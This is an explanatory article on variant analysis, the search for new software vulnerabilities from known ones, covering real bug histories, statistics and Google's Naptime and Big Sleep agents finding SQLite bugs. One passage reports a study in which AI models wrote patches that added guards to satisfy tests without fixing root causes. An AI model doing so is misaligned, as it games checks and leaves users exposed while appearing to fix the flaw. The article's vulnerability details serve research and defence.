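# Variant analysis: finding new software vulnerabilities from known ones, and what it shows about AI models

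## What is variant analysis, and how often does one bug lead to another?

Variant analysis is a way of finding new security bugs in software by looking for ones similar to a known bug, usually one with a published fix. A variant can be the same mistake in another function, another way to trigger a flaw that was only partly fixed, or a copy of the faulty code in a different program. Security researchers have done this by hand for years. Attackers do it too, and now so do AI systems. The bugs found this way were previously unknown, but it is hard to determine how much of each discovery is due to the information about the earlier bug.

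Definitions of variant analysis differ. Stone (2022), writing for Project Zero, Google's in-house team of vulnerability researchers, included looking for the same pattern elsewhere, auditing the affected component more thoroughly, and working out why automated tests had missed the first bug. Zheng, Toffalini and colleagues, in *Squeezing Juicy Variant Bugs Out of Modern Browsers*, require a variant to share its root cause with a bug that developers have already fixed. The root cause is the mistake in the code that makes a bug possible, not the input that triggers it. In the wider usage, which fits how people search for variants, a variant is any bug that shares a root cause, a code pattern or an affected component with a known bug. The seed is the known bug, fix or code change that the search starts from.

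A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read a program's secret data or run their own code. Many of the worst are memory errors. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the space it set aside, and in a use-after-free, it keeps using memory it has already released. Developers fix a vulnerability with a patch, a change to the code. Version-control systems such as Git store each change as a commit, and the commit's diff lists the lines removed and added. In an open-source project, anyone can read the diff and see where the mistake was. Publicly reported vulnerabilities usually get a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, such as CVE-2022-22620.

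An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public, usually with a fix. A zero-day is one that the software's maintainers do not know about. Google's reviews of real attacks define zero-days differently. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts a vulnerability as a zero-day only if somebody maliciously exploited it before a patch was publicly available. An n-day can leave users as exposed as a zero-day if the fix is slow to reach them. ARM fixed a flaw in the driver for its Mali graphics chips in October 2022, and Google caught attackers using it in November, but Android did not include the fix until April 2023, according to Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023).

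Fuzzing automatically tests a program by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. It works better with a sanitizer, which is checking code that the compiler adds so that the program halts at an illegal memory access instead of continuing with corrupted data. Static analysis checks source code against rules without running it, and its usual problem is false positives, or reported bugs that are not real. An agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a code browser, a debugger and a shell.

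### Three tasks with different starting points

Variant analysis sits between two other jobs, and the difference lies mostly in what the searcher has at the start.

| Task | What the searcher is given | What the searcher must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a known bug | An n-day: a description, often the patch, sometimes an input that triggers it | A working attack on copies that still lack the patch |
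| Variant analysis | A seed: a known bug, its fix or a code change | A different bug that the maintainers do not know about |
| Open-ended discovery | The software, with no seed and no hint of where or what the bug is | Any bug that the maintainers do not know about |

Exploiting an n-day can be very hard, but the bug is already known. Variant analysis and open-ended discovery both end in a zero-day, and their bug reports may look identical. Only a record of what the searcher started with distinguishes them. This is why it matters that Google's agent Big Sleep started from a code change when it found an unknown bug in the database engine SQLite in 2024.

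Seeds also differ a lot in strength. A diff with a clear commit message shows the searcher where the mistake was and what type it was. A weaker seed may only give reason to suspect one component. In August 2019 Guang Gong of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 reported a use-after-free in the part of Chrome for Android that handles copy-protected media. A month later Man Yue Mo of Semmle, a code-analysis company, reported a similar bug in nearby code, and in April 2020 a third was discovered that attackers were already exploiting. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Stone treats Mo's bug as essentially the same as the exploited one. She concedes that this is debatable for Gong's bug, but it was at least an early sign that this code managed object lifetimes badly.

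### The kinds of variant

The simplest kind of variant is the same mistake elsewhere in the same program. Windows runs a helper process called splwow64 whenever a 32-bit application prints. Through CVE-2019-0880, an attacker who had already taken over an Internet Explorer process could send this helper a message of type 0x75 and control the source, destination and length of a memory copy inside it. The helper has more privileges than the browser, so the attacker could use the bug to gain privileges. Attackers exploited it, Microsoft patched it, and attackers then exploited CVE-2020-0986, which does the same thing with a message of type 0x6D. Stone compared the two pieces of code and found little difference apart from the message type and the positions of the attacker's values.

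Not every repeat is that close. Zheng and colleagues sorted 32 variants in Chromium, the open-source base of the Chrome browser, by what each had in common with its original, and some had more than one thing in common:

- Two were clones, with a single line copied and pasted.
- Eleven sat in sibling code, where two classes or branches do nearly the same job. After a fix to the list box in Chromium's PDF forms (CVE-2023-2932), for instance, the combo box next to it still lacked an equivalent check.
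- Thirteen involved the same dangerous function or variable in different surroundings.
- Nine reached the dangerous function indirectly, through a different chain of calls.

A text search will find a copied line and has a fair chance of finding a bug in a sibling class. It does badly on other kinds of variant, because the name of a common function matches far too much code and an exact pattern matches too little. Zheng and colleagues describe how a report of an integer overflow in August 2024 led Chromium's developers and outside researchers to search for related bugs for about a month. The searchers found a series of them, all in sibling code, but missed one behind a chain of calls.

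An incomplete fix produces a different kind of variant, in which the original mistake is still there and the attacker needs only another way to reach it. Internet Explorer's old script engine, JScript, has a garbage collector, which frees any object that nothing refers to. The engine failed to keep track of some variables, so a script could keep a reference to an object after the collector had freed it. In CVE-2018-8653, the untracked variable was the one named "this", inside one particular callback (a function that the engine calls partway through another operation). In CVE-2019-1367, it was the list of arguments inside the callback for sorting an array. Microsoft's patch for CVE-2019-1367 did not work at all, so the published demonstration still ran. The next patch, for CVE-2019-1429, fixed this bug and the same bug in a second callback. In CVE-2020-0674, the attacker only had to refer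 to an argument by its name instead of by its position in the list. Google attributed all four exploits to a single group, which used the same exploitation method each time.

Fixed bugs can also return. Safari's CVE-2022-22620 began as a use-after-free that Sergei Glazunov reported in 2013, in the code that remembers the state of pages a user has visited. Such code protects an object by reference counting, in which each part of the program that uses the object adds one to a count, and the program frees the memory only when the count reaches zero. Some functions here took a raw pointer, which doesn't add to the count, so a script could replace the saved state and free it while the browser was still using it. Stone (2022), who traced the bug's history, credits the 2013 developers with doing nearly everything right. They switched to counted references along every path to the bug, including a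 function that the original report had not used, and they added a test.

In December 2016 a developer tidying the code changed that function's argument back to a raw pointer, which reintroduced the bug. The commit touched 95 files, and Stone doubts that any reviewer could have worked out the security consequences of each change. The old test didn't catch the bug because it reached it by another route, which hardening from 2013 still blocked. The vulnerability remained for five years until Apple patched it again in January 2022, by which time attackers were exploiting it. The cause was the 2016 change rather than an incomplete patch, and the information needed to find the bug was in the public commit history the whole time.

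The last kind crosses from one project to another. ZDI, a programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers, wants to do this systematically by taking attacks on one vendor's product and looking for similar vulnerabilities in rival products. Sometimes the crossing is accidental. In 2022 the security firm Trail of Bits read a blog post about a bug in the programming language PHP, in which the length of a string, held as a 64-bit unsigned number, silently became a 32-bit signed number when the program passed it to a function. A signed 32-bit number can't exceed 2,147,483,647, so a larger length comes out wrong, possibly as a negative number. Trail of Bits' *Stranger Strings* describes how the firm then searched for the same class of mistake. Most of the hits were uninteresting, but one was in the PHP function that escapes quotation marks before text goes into an SQLite database. That function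 computed twice the string's length plus three, as an unsigned number, and passed the result to an SQLite function that expects a signed one.

The researchers' test crashed the PHP interpreter, and the crash was inside SQLite. They had expected a badly quoted string, and perhaps a way to inject database commands. To size its output, SQLite's formatting code adds the number of quotation marks, the number of input bytes and three. With 2,147,483,646 bytes and no quotation marks, the sum exceeds the integer limit and wraps round to a negative number. The code uses a small fixed buffer unless the result is more than 70 bytes, so it copies some two billion bytes into that buffer. The mistake had been in SQLite since October 2000 and was fixed in July 2022 (CVE-2022-35737). Trail of Bits confirmed that an attacker could use it to crash the program in every case, and to run code when SQLite was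 compiled without a common protection for the stack.

Whether the SQLite flaw is a variant of the PHP bug depends on how strictly one defines "variant". The quoting function in PHP repeats the seed's mistake exactly. The flaw inside SQLite also involves a length too big for a signed 32-bit number, but the error is in an addition rather than a conversion between types. The seed led the researchers to the right area of code, and an unexpected crash then led them to the SQLite flaw.

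### How common variants are

"How often does one bug lead to another?" can mean either what share of newly found bugs are related to a known one, or what share of known bugs have a relative that hasn't been found yet. Nearly all the available figures measure the first, but the second would be much more useful to someone looking for variants of a known bug.

The best-known figures come from Google's tracking of zero-days that attackers had used. Stone found that 6 of the 24 detected in 2020, or 25%, were closely related to publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. In 2022, 18 had been detected by 15 June, and Stone classed at least nine of them as variants of previously patched bugs. Four of those nine were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in 2021. For the whole of 2022, 17 of 41 were variants, or 41%, and eight of those 17 were variants of bugs that attackers had exploited in the previous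 two years.

These counts are small and depend partly on judgment. Stone doubted that anyone had exploited one of the six cases from 2020, a Firefox flaw that nobody could trigger without shutting down the process, but she counted it because Mozilla's advisory listed it as exploited. Without it, the share is 5 of 23, or 22%. The half-year figure of 50% fell to 41% for the full year.

Google's later reviews count the zero-days exploited each year, but not how many of them were variants. Stone and Sadowski (2024), in *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023*, report 97 exploited zero-days, and Charrier and colleagues report 90 for 2025. The 40% figure that people still quote is for 2022.

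It also describes only exploits that somebody caught and made public. A defender who has just analyzed one exploit knows what its variants would look like, and so is more likely to spot them than an attack built on something unfamiliar. This raises variants' share of detected exploits above their share of all exploits. Google lists better detection of variants as one possible reason for the rise since 2020, along with better recognition that a detected exploit is a variant, heavier use of variants by attackers, and less thorough fixes. It suspects a mixture of all four.

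It is just as easy to undercount variants, because an analyst who never finds the older bug will record the new one as unrelated. Linking the Safari flaw to its ancestor took a search through nine years of commits. The set of exploits that get detected also changes from year to year. Charrier and colleagues think attackers have become better at hiding, which may explain part of the recent fall in browser attacks, and researchers cannot correct for exploits that no one detected. Even a complete record of attacks would overstate how common variants are among bugs in general if, as seems likely, attackers prefer the exploits that are easiest to develop.

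The Chromium study avoids some of this because it starts from bug reports rather than attacks. Zheng and colleagues collected 342 reports from outside researchers that earned a bounty between October 2023 and October 2024, leaving out bugs found internally at Google or by its fuzzing system. Of these, 252 concerned memory corruption, and 32 of those (12.7%) were variants. The "approximately 10%" in the paper's introduction fits only if the 32 variants are divided by all 342 reports, including 90 of other types that the search for variants did not cover. In the introduction, they also attribute around 40% of exploits to variants, but this is Google's figure for all products in 2022, not a finding about Chromium.

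The study counts a bug as a variant only if its finder worked from knowledge of the earlier one. A bug that somebody found independently goes into the other group, even if it later turned out to resemble an old one. So 12.7% measures how much of the bounty pool came from hunting for variants, and the share of memory bugs that resemble a known one may well be higher.

Zheng and colleagues also found that variants had been in the code for over three years on average before anyone reported them, compared with 347 days for other bugs. They describe this as 2.26 times longer, which matches the two averages only if it means 226% more, or a little over three times as long. They conclude that variants are harder to detect. That may be right, since they cite a figure that fuzzing reaches only 29% of Chromium's code, which leaves plenty of room for undetected bugs. But a bug's age at discovery also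 depends on where people look. Someone looking for variants of a known bug searches old code on purpose, while the comparison group also includes new mistakes that people catch within weeks.

There is less evidence on how many known bugs are incompletely fixed. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, gathered 25,113 CVEs with patches in open-source projects and found 1,646 that had needed more than one patch. They read through all 1,646 and judged that the first fix had been incomplete in 641, or 2.6% of the 25,113 CVEs. This must be an undercount, because it includes only follow-up patches filed under the original CVE number, and a remaining vulnerability often gets its own number. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, cite earlier work that put incomplete fixes at 12% of all security fixes.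 Neither figure includes variants in other projects or variants that nobody has found yet.

### Why fixes leave variants behind

A bug report normally includes a proof of concept, an input or short script that shows one way to trigger the bug. Once the developer makes a change that stops the proof of concept from working, everyone has a reason to consider the bug fixed. Google says a patch must be both correct, so that nobody can exploit the vulnerability any more, and comprehensive, so that it covers every place that needs the fix. A patch that blocks only the demonstrated path may be neither. Google adds that the people who report bugs share some of the responsibility, since they often do not check how the patch works or try related attacks.

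A fix in the font library FreeType failed because its check came slightly too late in the code. In 2014 a Project Zero researcher reported that an image with huge dimensions, embedded in a font, could make the library reserve too little memory. The developers added a check that rejected large dimensions, but they placed it after the code that cuts the width and height from 32 bits to 16. A large enough number loses its upper half and can come out small, so it passes the check, and the code then reads in the image at its original size. Attackers were exploiting this flaw in October 2020. The new patch moved the check up a few lines and applied it to the original numbers.

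Liu and colleagues studied the causes of 26 incomplete fixes in the Linux kernel. Some developers had treated only a symptom, such as a null-pointer crash caused by a missing lock. Others understood the fault but overlooked similar code elsewhere. One fix covered several file systems but missed tmpfs, which keeps its files in memory. A third group understood the fault but made a mistake in writing the fix. Qi and colleagues describe a mistake of this kind in XFS, another Linux file system. The patch rejected any count above a maximum, but the variable could hold negative numbers, which passed the check. A second patch changed the variable's type 18 days later. Most of the kernel's bad fixes went uncorrected for longer, typically 50 to 200 days, and Liu and colleagues found one that lasted 1,564 days.

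Haste also contributes. Stone points out that a vendor has to protect users quickly and also fix the problem everywhere, and that these aims can conflict. Looking for every variant of a bug takes time, and the original bug stays unfixed in the meantime.

AI models now write security patches too, and their patches tend to fail in a familiar way. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two models from spring 2026, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for the password-manager company 1Password. They gave the models six serious vulnerabilities, including a sandbox escape in Chrome and the Linux flaw known as Copy Fail. All six had become public so recently that the fixes were unlikely to be in the training data. The test conditions ranged from a single attempt to free exploration of the code, and the instructions varied in accuracy.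 A patch passed only if it closed every known path to the vulnerability and did not wrongly change how the program behaved.

Few patches passed. Models often protected only some of the vulnerable paths, or added a guard that satisfied the tests without fixing the root cause. The team had predicted that more than 30% of patches would fail or add new vulnerabilities, and reports that the results were worse than expected.

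Mierczuk and colleagues made the test severe by deliberately choosing vulnerabilities whose official fixes spread over several files, functions or code paths, where partial fixes are most likely. The two models did much of the grading themselves, and people stepped in when the models disagreed. Because the official patch was also the standard of completeness, the human developers could not score badly, so the experiment cannot show whether models leave more unfixed than people do. It does give a reason to expect that patched bugs will continue to provide seeds with unfixed variants nearby, whether models or people write the patches.

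## How did Google's Big Sleep find the SQLite bug, and was it variant analysis?

Google's researchers have been trying to automate the search for variants since mid-2023. Their first system, Project Naptime, gave language models the tools of a human bug hunter. Its successor, Big Sleep, found a previously unknown memory error in SQLite in October 2024. The team believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. The team presented the work as variant analysis, and the agent did start from an earlier change to SQLite's code. But that change had little to do with the bug, and SQLite's records show that the bug did not exist until after the change.

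### Project Naptime

Glazunov and Brand (2024) introduced Naptime on Project Zero's blog in June 2024 and described "a particular focus on automating variant analysis". The name comes from the hope that the researchers could nap while it did their jobs. Naptime has no model of its own. It gives whichever model the researcher plugs in four tools, which imitate how a person works through a large program:

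- The code browser shows the source of any function or variable and lists the other places that refer to it.
- The Python tool runs short scripts in a sandbox, for arithmetic and for building inputs that have to be exact to the byte.
- The debugger runs the target program on an input, stops at a chosen line and shows the value of an expression there.
- The reporter lets the agent announce success or give up.

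When the model reports success, the result counts only after a separate controller has checked it, normally by confirming that the program crashed. The researchers compile the target with AddressSanitizer so that an illegal memory access reliably crashes the program. The check matters because language models are good at writing plausible accounts of vulnerabilities that don't exist.

The automatic check also makes it practical to run many attempts, because the controller picks out any that worked and nobody has to read them all. Glazunov and Brand had hoped a model would consider several theories about a program within one attempt, but found this very inefficient. Naptime instead starts several independent attempts, each of which can follow a different theory.

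Glazunov and Brand tested Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests Meta had published earlier that year. Meta had concluded that language models did badly on them. Its version gave the model a whole C++ file and asked for an input that would break the program, without letting the model reason in writing or try again. The two researchers thought this was unrealistically hard.

One of their examples shows why. The program reads a number, then a length, then a string of that length, and copies the string into a 32-byte buffer without checking that it fits. With Meta's prompt, GPT-4 answered with a row of letters, which the program would have misread as the number and an impossible length. With Naptime, it first made much the same mistake by leaving out the opening number. After getting the error message "couldn't read string", it worked out that its input was misaligned, added the missing number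 and overran the buffer on the next run.

The best score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer-overflow tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the "advanced memory corruption" tests. The two higher scores come from GPT-4 Turbo using Naptime with up to 20 attempts at each problem, so some of the gain comes from trying more often. The tools clearly account for most of the gain on buffer overflows, since GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 with a single Naptime attempt and only 0.20 with 20 attempts at Meta's prompt. The evidence for the tools' effect is more mixed on memory corruption.

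| GPT-4 Turbo on "advanced memory corruption" | Original tests | After removing an easy crash |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, one attempt | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Meta's prompt with AddressSanitizer, one attempt | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt with AddressSanitizer, 20 attempts | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, one attempt | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 0.76 | 0.55 |

The second column shows the scores after Glazunov and Brand removed a shortcut they had noticed in many of the test programs. A function for decoding characters halted the program whenever it met one it could not decode, so almost any garbage input would cause a crash. Removing the shortcut lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.55. The models are long obsolete and the scores matter only as history, but a deliberate halt of this kind also played a part in the SQLite discovery.

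Another of their side experiments is relevant to how much a lead helps a model. Meta's prompt for the buffer-overflow tests did not mention that the model had to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence saying so, the score of a small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 with 20 attempts.

They did not think this made Naptime a security researcher. Each test contains a bug that the model can reach through the program's input. In real work, they wrote, "a large part of security research is finding the right places to look", along with understanding what an attacker can control in a large system. They compared solving the tests to the narrow fuzzing that a human reviewer might do after choosing a piece of code. A seed partly fills this gap by giving the agent a place to look.

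### The set-up on SQLite

Naptime became Big Sleep when Google DeepMind joined the project. Google Project Zero gives two reasons for having the agent do variant analysis. First, attackers kept exploiting variants of patched bugs, which suggested that fuzzing was missing them and that looking for them by hand was worthwhile. Second, the team thought variant analysis suited the models better than open-ended discovery, because a known bug removes much of the ambiguity. The agent can start with a definite theory that there was a bug here and there is probably a similar one somewhere.

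The Big Sleep team chose SQLite because another team had already found a bug in it. Earlier in 2024, Team Atlanta, a competitor in an AI security contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had found a null-pointer dereference, meaning that the program followed a pointer that led nowhere. Such a bug usually only crashes the program, and the Big Sleep team wanted to see whether its agent could find something more serious.

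The team had been measuring its progress on small programs with known vulnerabilities, and this was its first extensive experiment on real software. It collected recent commits to SQLite and removed trivial and documentation-only ones by hand. For each remaining commit, the team gave the agent the commit message and the diff, and asked it to review the latest version of the code for related issues that the developers might not have fixed.

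As described, the selection of commits wasn't limited to security fixes, or even to bug fixes. The prompt was worded as though every commit might have left a problem behind.

### From the seed to the crash

The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro and started from a commit dated 4 June 2024. SQLite's *Check-in [1976c3f7]* (2024) describes an improvement to how SQLite plans queries on virtual tables and a fix for a ticket in the project's bug tracker, but does not mention security.

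A virtual table looks like any other table to the person writing a query, but program code supplies its rows. For example, the virtual table generate_series(1,10,1) produces the numbers 1 to 10 in steps of 1. Before SQLite runs a query on a virtual table, its planner passes a list of the query's conditions to the table's code, which picks out the ones it can use to save work.

The seed changed what went into this list. Suppose a query asks for rows where a has some value and either of two other sets of conditions holds. The condition on a applies to both alternatives. Previously, when the planner considered one alternative, it passed along only that alternative's conditions and left out the condition on a. The June commit made it include the outer conditions too, and added a helper function to keep track of the numbering. The change was large, and Google Project Zero calls it "non-obvious".

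The agent summarised the commit reasonably well. It suspected that the planner had previously mixed up the numbering of conditions, and said the most likely vulnerability was in two planner functions the commit had changed, allocateIndexInfo and whereLoopAddVirtualOne. It read the surrounding code for several steps, then ran a modified version of the commit's own test in the debugger.

The test failed because it builds its virtual table with a module called tcl, which the team had not compiled into the agent's copy of SQLite. The program stopped with the message "no such module: tcl". The agent recognised the problem and searched the source for built-in virtual tables, because its theory still required one. It found several in the code of SQLite's command-line program and chose one of them, generate_series, as a starting point.

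A few steps later, the agent could build a query that reached whereLoopAddVirtualOne, one of the functions it suspected. With a generate_series table, that function leads to seriesBestIndex, generate_series's own code for choosing among the conditions. The program crashed in seriesBestIndex, and the planner functions the agent had suspected were not at fault.

Until this point the agent had been vague about what it was trying to trigger, and had written only of "incorrect constraint handling". The team says that the full record reads a little like a human researcher's, with one idea at the start, others along the way, and a test at the end that triggers a slightly different bug. The explanation became much better after the crash. The agent identified the field that held the bad value, worked out which kind of condition would produce it, and wrote a one-line query to show it:

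`SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;`

The team thought the agent's closing summary was almost ready to send to the developers. In the analysis before it, the agent mixed up the numbers of the columns stop and step, but this did not affect the result.

The published extracts do not include the query that caused the first crash, so readers cannot tell whether the agent added a condition on the row number deliberately, as an unusual case worth trying, or by chance.

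The agent also relied on prior knowledge of SQLite. In other runs, it often went straight to generate_series without looking up which virtual tables existed. The researchers found it hard to see how to trigger the bug even with the explanation, and said the agent seemed to know a lot more about SQLite than they did.

### What the bug was

Each condition in the planner's list has a field called iColumn, which holds the number of the column the condition applies to. In generate_series the columns are value (0), start (1), stop (2) and step (3). SQLite also gives every row an identifying number, the rowid. The rowid isn't one of the table's columns, so SQLite sets iColumn to −1 for a condition on it. All code that reads iColumn has to handle −1.

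The function seriesBestIndex records information about the conditions in aIdx, an array of seven integers. It subtracts 1 from the column number to get the array index, iCol, so start goes to index 0, stop to 1 and step to 2. The rowid's column number is −1, so a rowid condition gives an index of −2. When that condition is an equality, as in the agent's query, the function writes to memory just below the array, which is a stack buffer underflow.

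The compiler determines what lies below the array in memory. In the team's tests, it was a pointer that the function uses to step through the list of conditions. Each integer in the array is four bytes, so index −2 begins eight bytes below the array, where an eight-byte pointer would start. The write replaced the lower half of the pointer with a small number, the position of the rowid condition in the list. On the next loop iteration, the function followed the damaged pointer. Google Project Zero calls this "a likely exploitable condition", though it does not describe an exploit.

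The function's older version handled this case correctly because it ignored conditions on any column numbered below start, which included both value and the rowid. On 22 August 2024, in SQLite's *Check-in [d50b784807]* (2024), the developers made generate_series use conditions on value, so that a query for values between two limits no longer had to generate the whole series. They replaced the old test with one that checked only for value, which let conditions on the rowid through.

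| Condition on | Column number | Before 22 August 2024 | With the bug | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rowid | −1 | Ignored | Written below the array | Ignored |
| value | 0 | Ignored | Handled separately | Handled separately |
| start, stop, step | 1, 2, 3 | Places 0, 1, 2 | Places 0, 1, 2 | Places 0, 1, 2 |

In the agent's test, an assertion stopped the program before it could corrupt memory. An assertion is a line of code stating something that should always be true. A debug build checks the statement and halts if it is false, while a release build omits the check to run faster. Just before the write, seriesBestIndex asserts that iCol is between 0 and 2. This is probably the assertion that SQLite (2018) added to generate_series "to verify assumptions about the design". The Big Sleep team had given its agent a debug build, so −2 failed the check and the program aborted. In a release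 build, the write would have gone ahead.

So the agent's evidence was a failed assertion, and the published account of what would happen in a release build comes from the researchers' own testing. A few months earlier, halts of this sort had inflated the CyberSecEval 2 scores when they indicated only bad input, whereas the halt in SQLite indicated a real memory error. The automatic check cannot tell these cases apart, so someone still has to determine whether a crash reflects a real error.

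The team reported the bug in early October, and the developers fixed it the same day. The fix, dated 9 October (SQLite, 2024), restored the old test for columns below start and put the new handling of value inside it. The bug had existed for 48 days but had not reached an official release, so ordinary users were never exposed to it.

### Why fuzzers had missed it

A single short query triggers the bug, but years of heavy fuzzing had missed it, mainly because the usual fuzzing set-ups did not contain the faulty code. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects, builds SQLite without generate_series. A separate test program for fuzzing SQLite included an older copy of seriesBestIndex that did not have the bug. There was a configuration for fuzzing the same command-line program that Big Sleep was given, but few people seem to use it.

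Google Project Zero then tried to find the bug with AFL, a general-purpose fuzzer. The researchers followed SQLite's own instructions, used the command-line program as the target, and included the words "generate_series" and "rowid" in the starting inputs. AFL had not found the bug after 150 CPU-hours. They then made the job easier, for instance by adding the necessary words to the dictionary AFL uses to alter inputs, but AFL still seemed able to find the bug quickly only if it started with an input very close to the crashing query.

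AFL's method largely explains why it missed the bug. It changes inputs at random and keeps those that make the program run new code, which lets it approach a hidden bug gradually. That gave it almost no guidance here, because an ordinary query that gives generate_series a starting value already runs the faulty lines, and the crash comes from one unusual number passing through them. AFL also works poorly on SQL, since the database rejects most randomly changed queries as ungrammatical.

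None of this shows that an agent is better at finding bugs than a fuzzer. The bug was less than seven weeks old, the standard fuzzing set-ups could not have hit it, and the new fuzzing attempt used a tool that the researchers admit was a poor match. They concluded that a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities. They also thought an agent might find a different set of bugs. This bug seems to be an example, because code coverage gives a fuzzer little help in reaching it.

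### Whether this was variant analysis

The seed in Big Sleep's successful run was not a reported vulnerability, and the team says the bug is "only loosely related" to it. In *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, the software developer Simon Willison nonetheless concluded that language models are well suited to checking for variants of "previously reported vulnerabilities". That was a natural reading, given how Google Project Zero explained its motives.

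The team defends this by saying that it often happens when people do variant analysis by hand, because understanding one bug in a codebase leads a researcher to other problems. That is a fair description of how people work. Trail of Bits started from a bug in PHP and found a flaw in SQLite that involved a different mistake. If that search was variant analysis, Big Sleep's arguably was too.

Trail of Bits, though, started with a specific error to look for, while Big Sleep's agent started with a commit that improved query planning and had to come up with a theory of what might be wrong with it. As far as the published extracts show, the theory was wrong, because it concerned how the planner numbered conditions and the actual fault was in how one table's code handled a special column number.

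The dates weaken the connection further. The seed commit is from 4 June, and the developers introduced the bug eleven weeks later, on 22 August. When they fixed the bug, they named the August commit as the cause. The June commit did not touch the file that contains generate_series. The agent's prompt asked for related issues that might not have been fixed, but this bug did not exist in June.

The case for calling the bug a variant is that it involves the same interface as the seed commit. The commit corrected how SQLite's planner passes conditions to virtual tables, and the bug was in how one virtual table, generate_series, received them. The diff also contained a clue. Its changes to SQLite's full-text search, which is also a virtual table, show code that treats a negative column number as the rowid, a convention that generate_series failed to follow. A careful reader could have asked whether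 every other virtual table followed it. The published extracts don't suggest that the agent reasoned this way, since it mentions the rowid only after the crash, but they omit many of its steps.

By the strict definition that Zheng and colleagues use, the bug is not a variant, because it does not share a root cause with one that developers had already fixed. In the wider usage, it qualifies only because it is in the same component, and a component broad enough to include both pieces of code also includes every virtual table in SQLite. It is probably fairest to say that Big Sleep was doing variant analysis, but the bug it found was barely a variant.

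The seed could still have been useful, because the agent had to choose some part of a large program to examine, and the seed sent it to a small one, virtual tables. Finding the bug also depended partly on chance. If the team had compiled in the tcl module, the agent's first test would have run on a different virtual table, and it might never have tried generate_series in that run.

A run starting from the August commit would have made a more informative comparison. That commit was only weeks old at the time of the experiment and changed far more than documentation, so it may well have been in the team's collection. An agent starting from it would have had the faulty lines in its prompt, so finding the bug would have been closer to reviewing new code than to hunting for variants. Google Project Zero does not say whether any run started from this commit or, if so, what it found.

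The team also doesn't say how many commits it used, how many attempts the agent made from each, how many of those failed, or what the whole experiment cost. The published Naptime evaluation included all its scores for one, 10 and 20 attempts, and the number of steps allowed in each attempt. For SQLite, the team reports one success but not the total number of attempts, so the success rate can't be calculated. The phrase "this successful run" implies that other runs failed, but not how many.

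The total number of runs also affects whether the find should be called variant analysis. If the team started many runs from commits scattered across SQLite, the seeds may have worked mainly by spreading the agent's attention over the program, and at least one run would have had a good chance of reaching generate_series regardless of its seed. This particular seed is more likely to have contributed something if there were only a few runs. The team did call its results "highly experimental", and it published enough of the successful run for outsiders to check the seed against SQLite's history, which it did not do for Big Sleep's next well-known find.

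### The second SQLite bug

On 15 July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite vulnerability, CVE-2025-6965, this time one that attackers already knew about. In *A summer of security* (2025), Walker, the company's president of global affairs, wrote that the agent found it "based on intel from Google Threat Intelligence", the group that tracks hackers. Google believed this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent to directly foil an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

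The bug affects queries that calculate totals or other aggregates over a very large number of columns. SQLite numbers the columns as it goes. According to Google's advisory, which Oracle engineer Coopersmith forwarded to a security mailing list, the program cuts this number from 32 bits to a signed 16-bit value, which cannot exceed 32,767. Beyond that point the number turns negative. A debug build stops at an assertion, while a release build uses the negative number as an array index and reads and writes outside the array. Both Big Sleep finds therefore involve a negative array index and an assertion that catches it, but the index is negative for different reasons. Google does not suggest in its statements that the first find led to the second.

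Google found the second bug after its threat intelligence group saw signs that attackers were preparing to use a zero-day, a Google spokesperson said in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. The group could not immediately tell what the vulnerability was, and it passed "limited indicators" to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the bug. Google would not say what the indicators were or who the attackers were.

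Two days after the announcement, Joyce (2025), a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a person in Big Sleep's place would have had to pore over two versions of the open-source code to see where the vulnerability was. This may mean that the agent received two versions and looked for the bug in the differences between them, which would make the lead a code change, as in 2024. But she was describing what a human would have had to do, and she does not identify the versions. Her remark is harder to interpret because the official catalogue entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), lists every release before 3.50.2 as affected. If that is literally true, comparing two of those releases would not have shown the mistake being introduced, but it may only mean that nobody traced when the bug first appeared.

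The entry is also more modest than the announcement. It credits the discovery to Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep", whereas Walker credits the agent. It rates the flaw's severity as high, at 7.2 out of 10, while Walker calls it critical. In April 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment that records a proof of concept but no attacks. That is consistent with Google having stopped the attackers in time, but also with their never having been close to using the bug.

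Nobody outside Google can say how hard the search was, because so little is known about the lead. The task differed from the 2024 experiment, in which the agent had a commit and a general expectation that something might be wrong nearby. In 2025 the people running Big Sleep had good reason to believe that a usable vulnerability existed, because they had seen attackers preparing to use one. They may also have known which program it was in. If so, the agent had no known bug to work from, but it had evidence that there was a bug to find, which neither variant analysis nor open-ended discovery normally provides.

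## How do systems that search from a patch work, and how accurate are they?

Big Sleep's agent read a commit and then chose what to look for. Most research systems that search for variants instead turn a patch into an explicit rule and apply it across a whole program, which makes it easier to see what the seed contributed and to count the mistakes. There are two main designs. In one, a language model assesses every place where the rule might apply. In the other, the model writes a small program, called a checker or a query, that does the searching.

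Both designs have found real bugs in the Linux kernel, mostly simple mistakes that developers have repeated in many places. Roughly a third to a half of the reports are false, and many of the true ones are not security problems.

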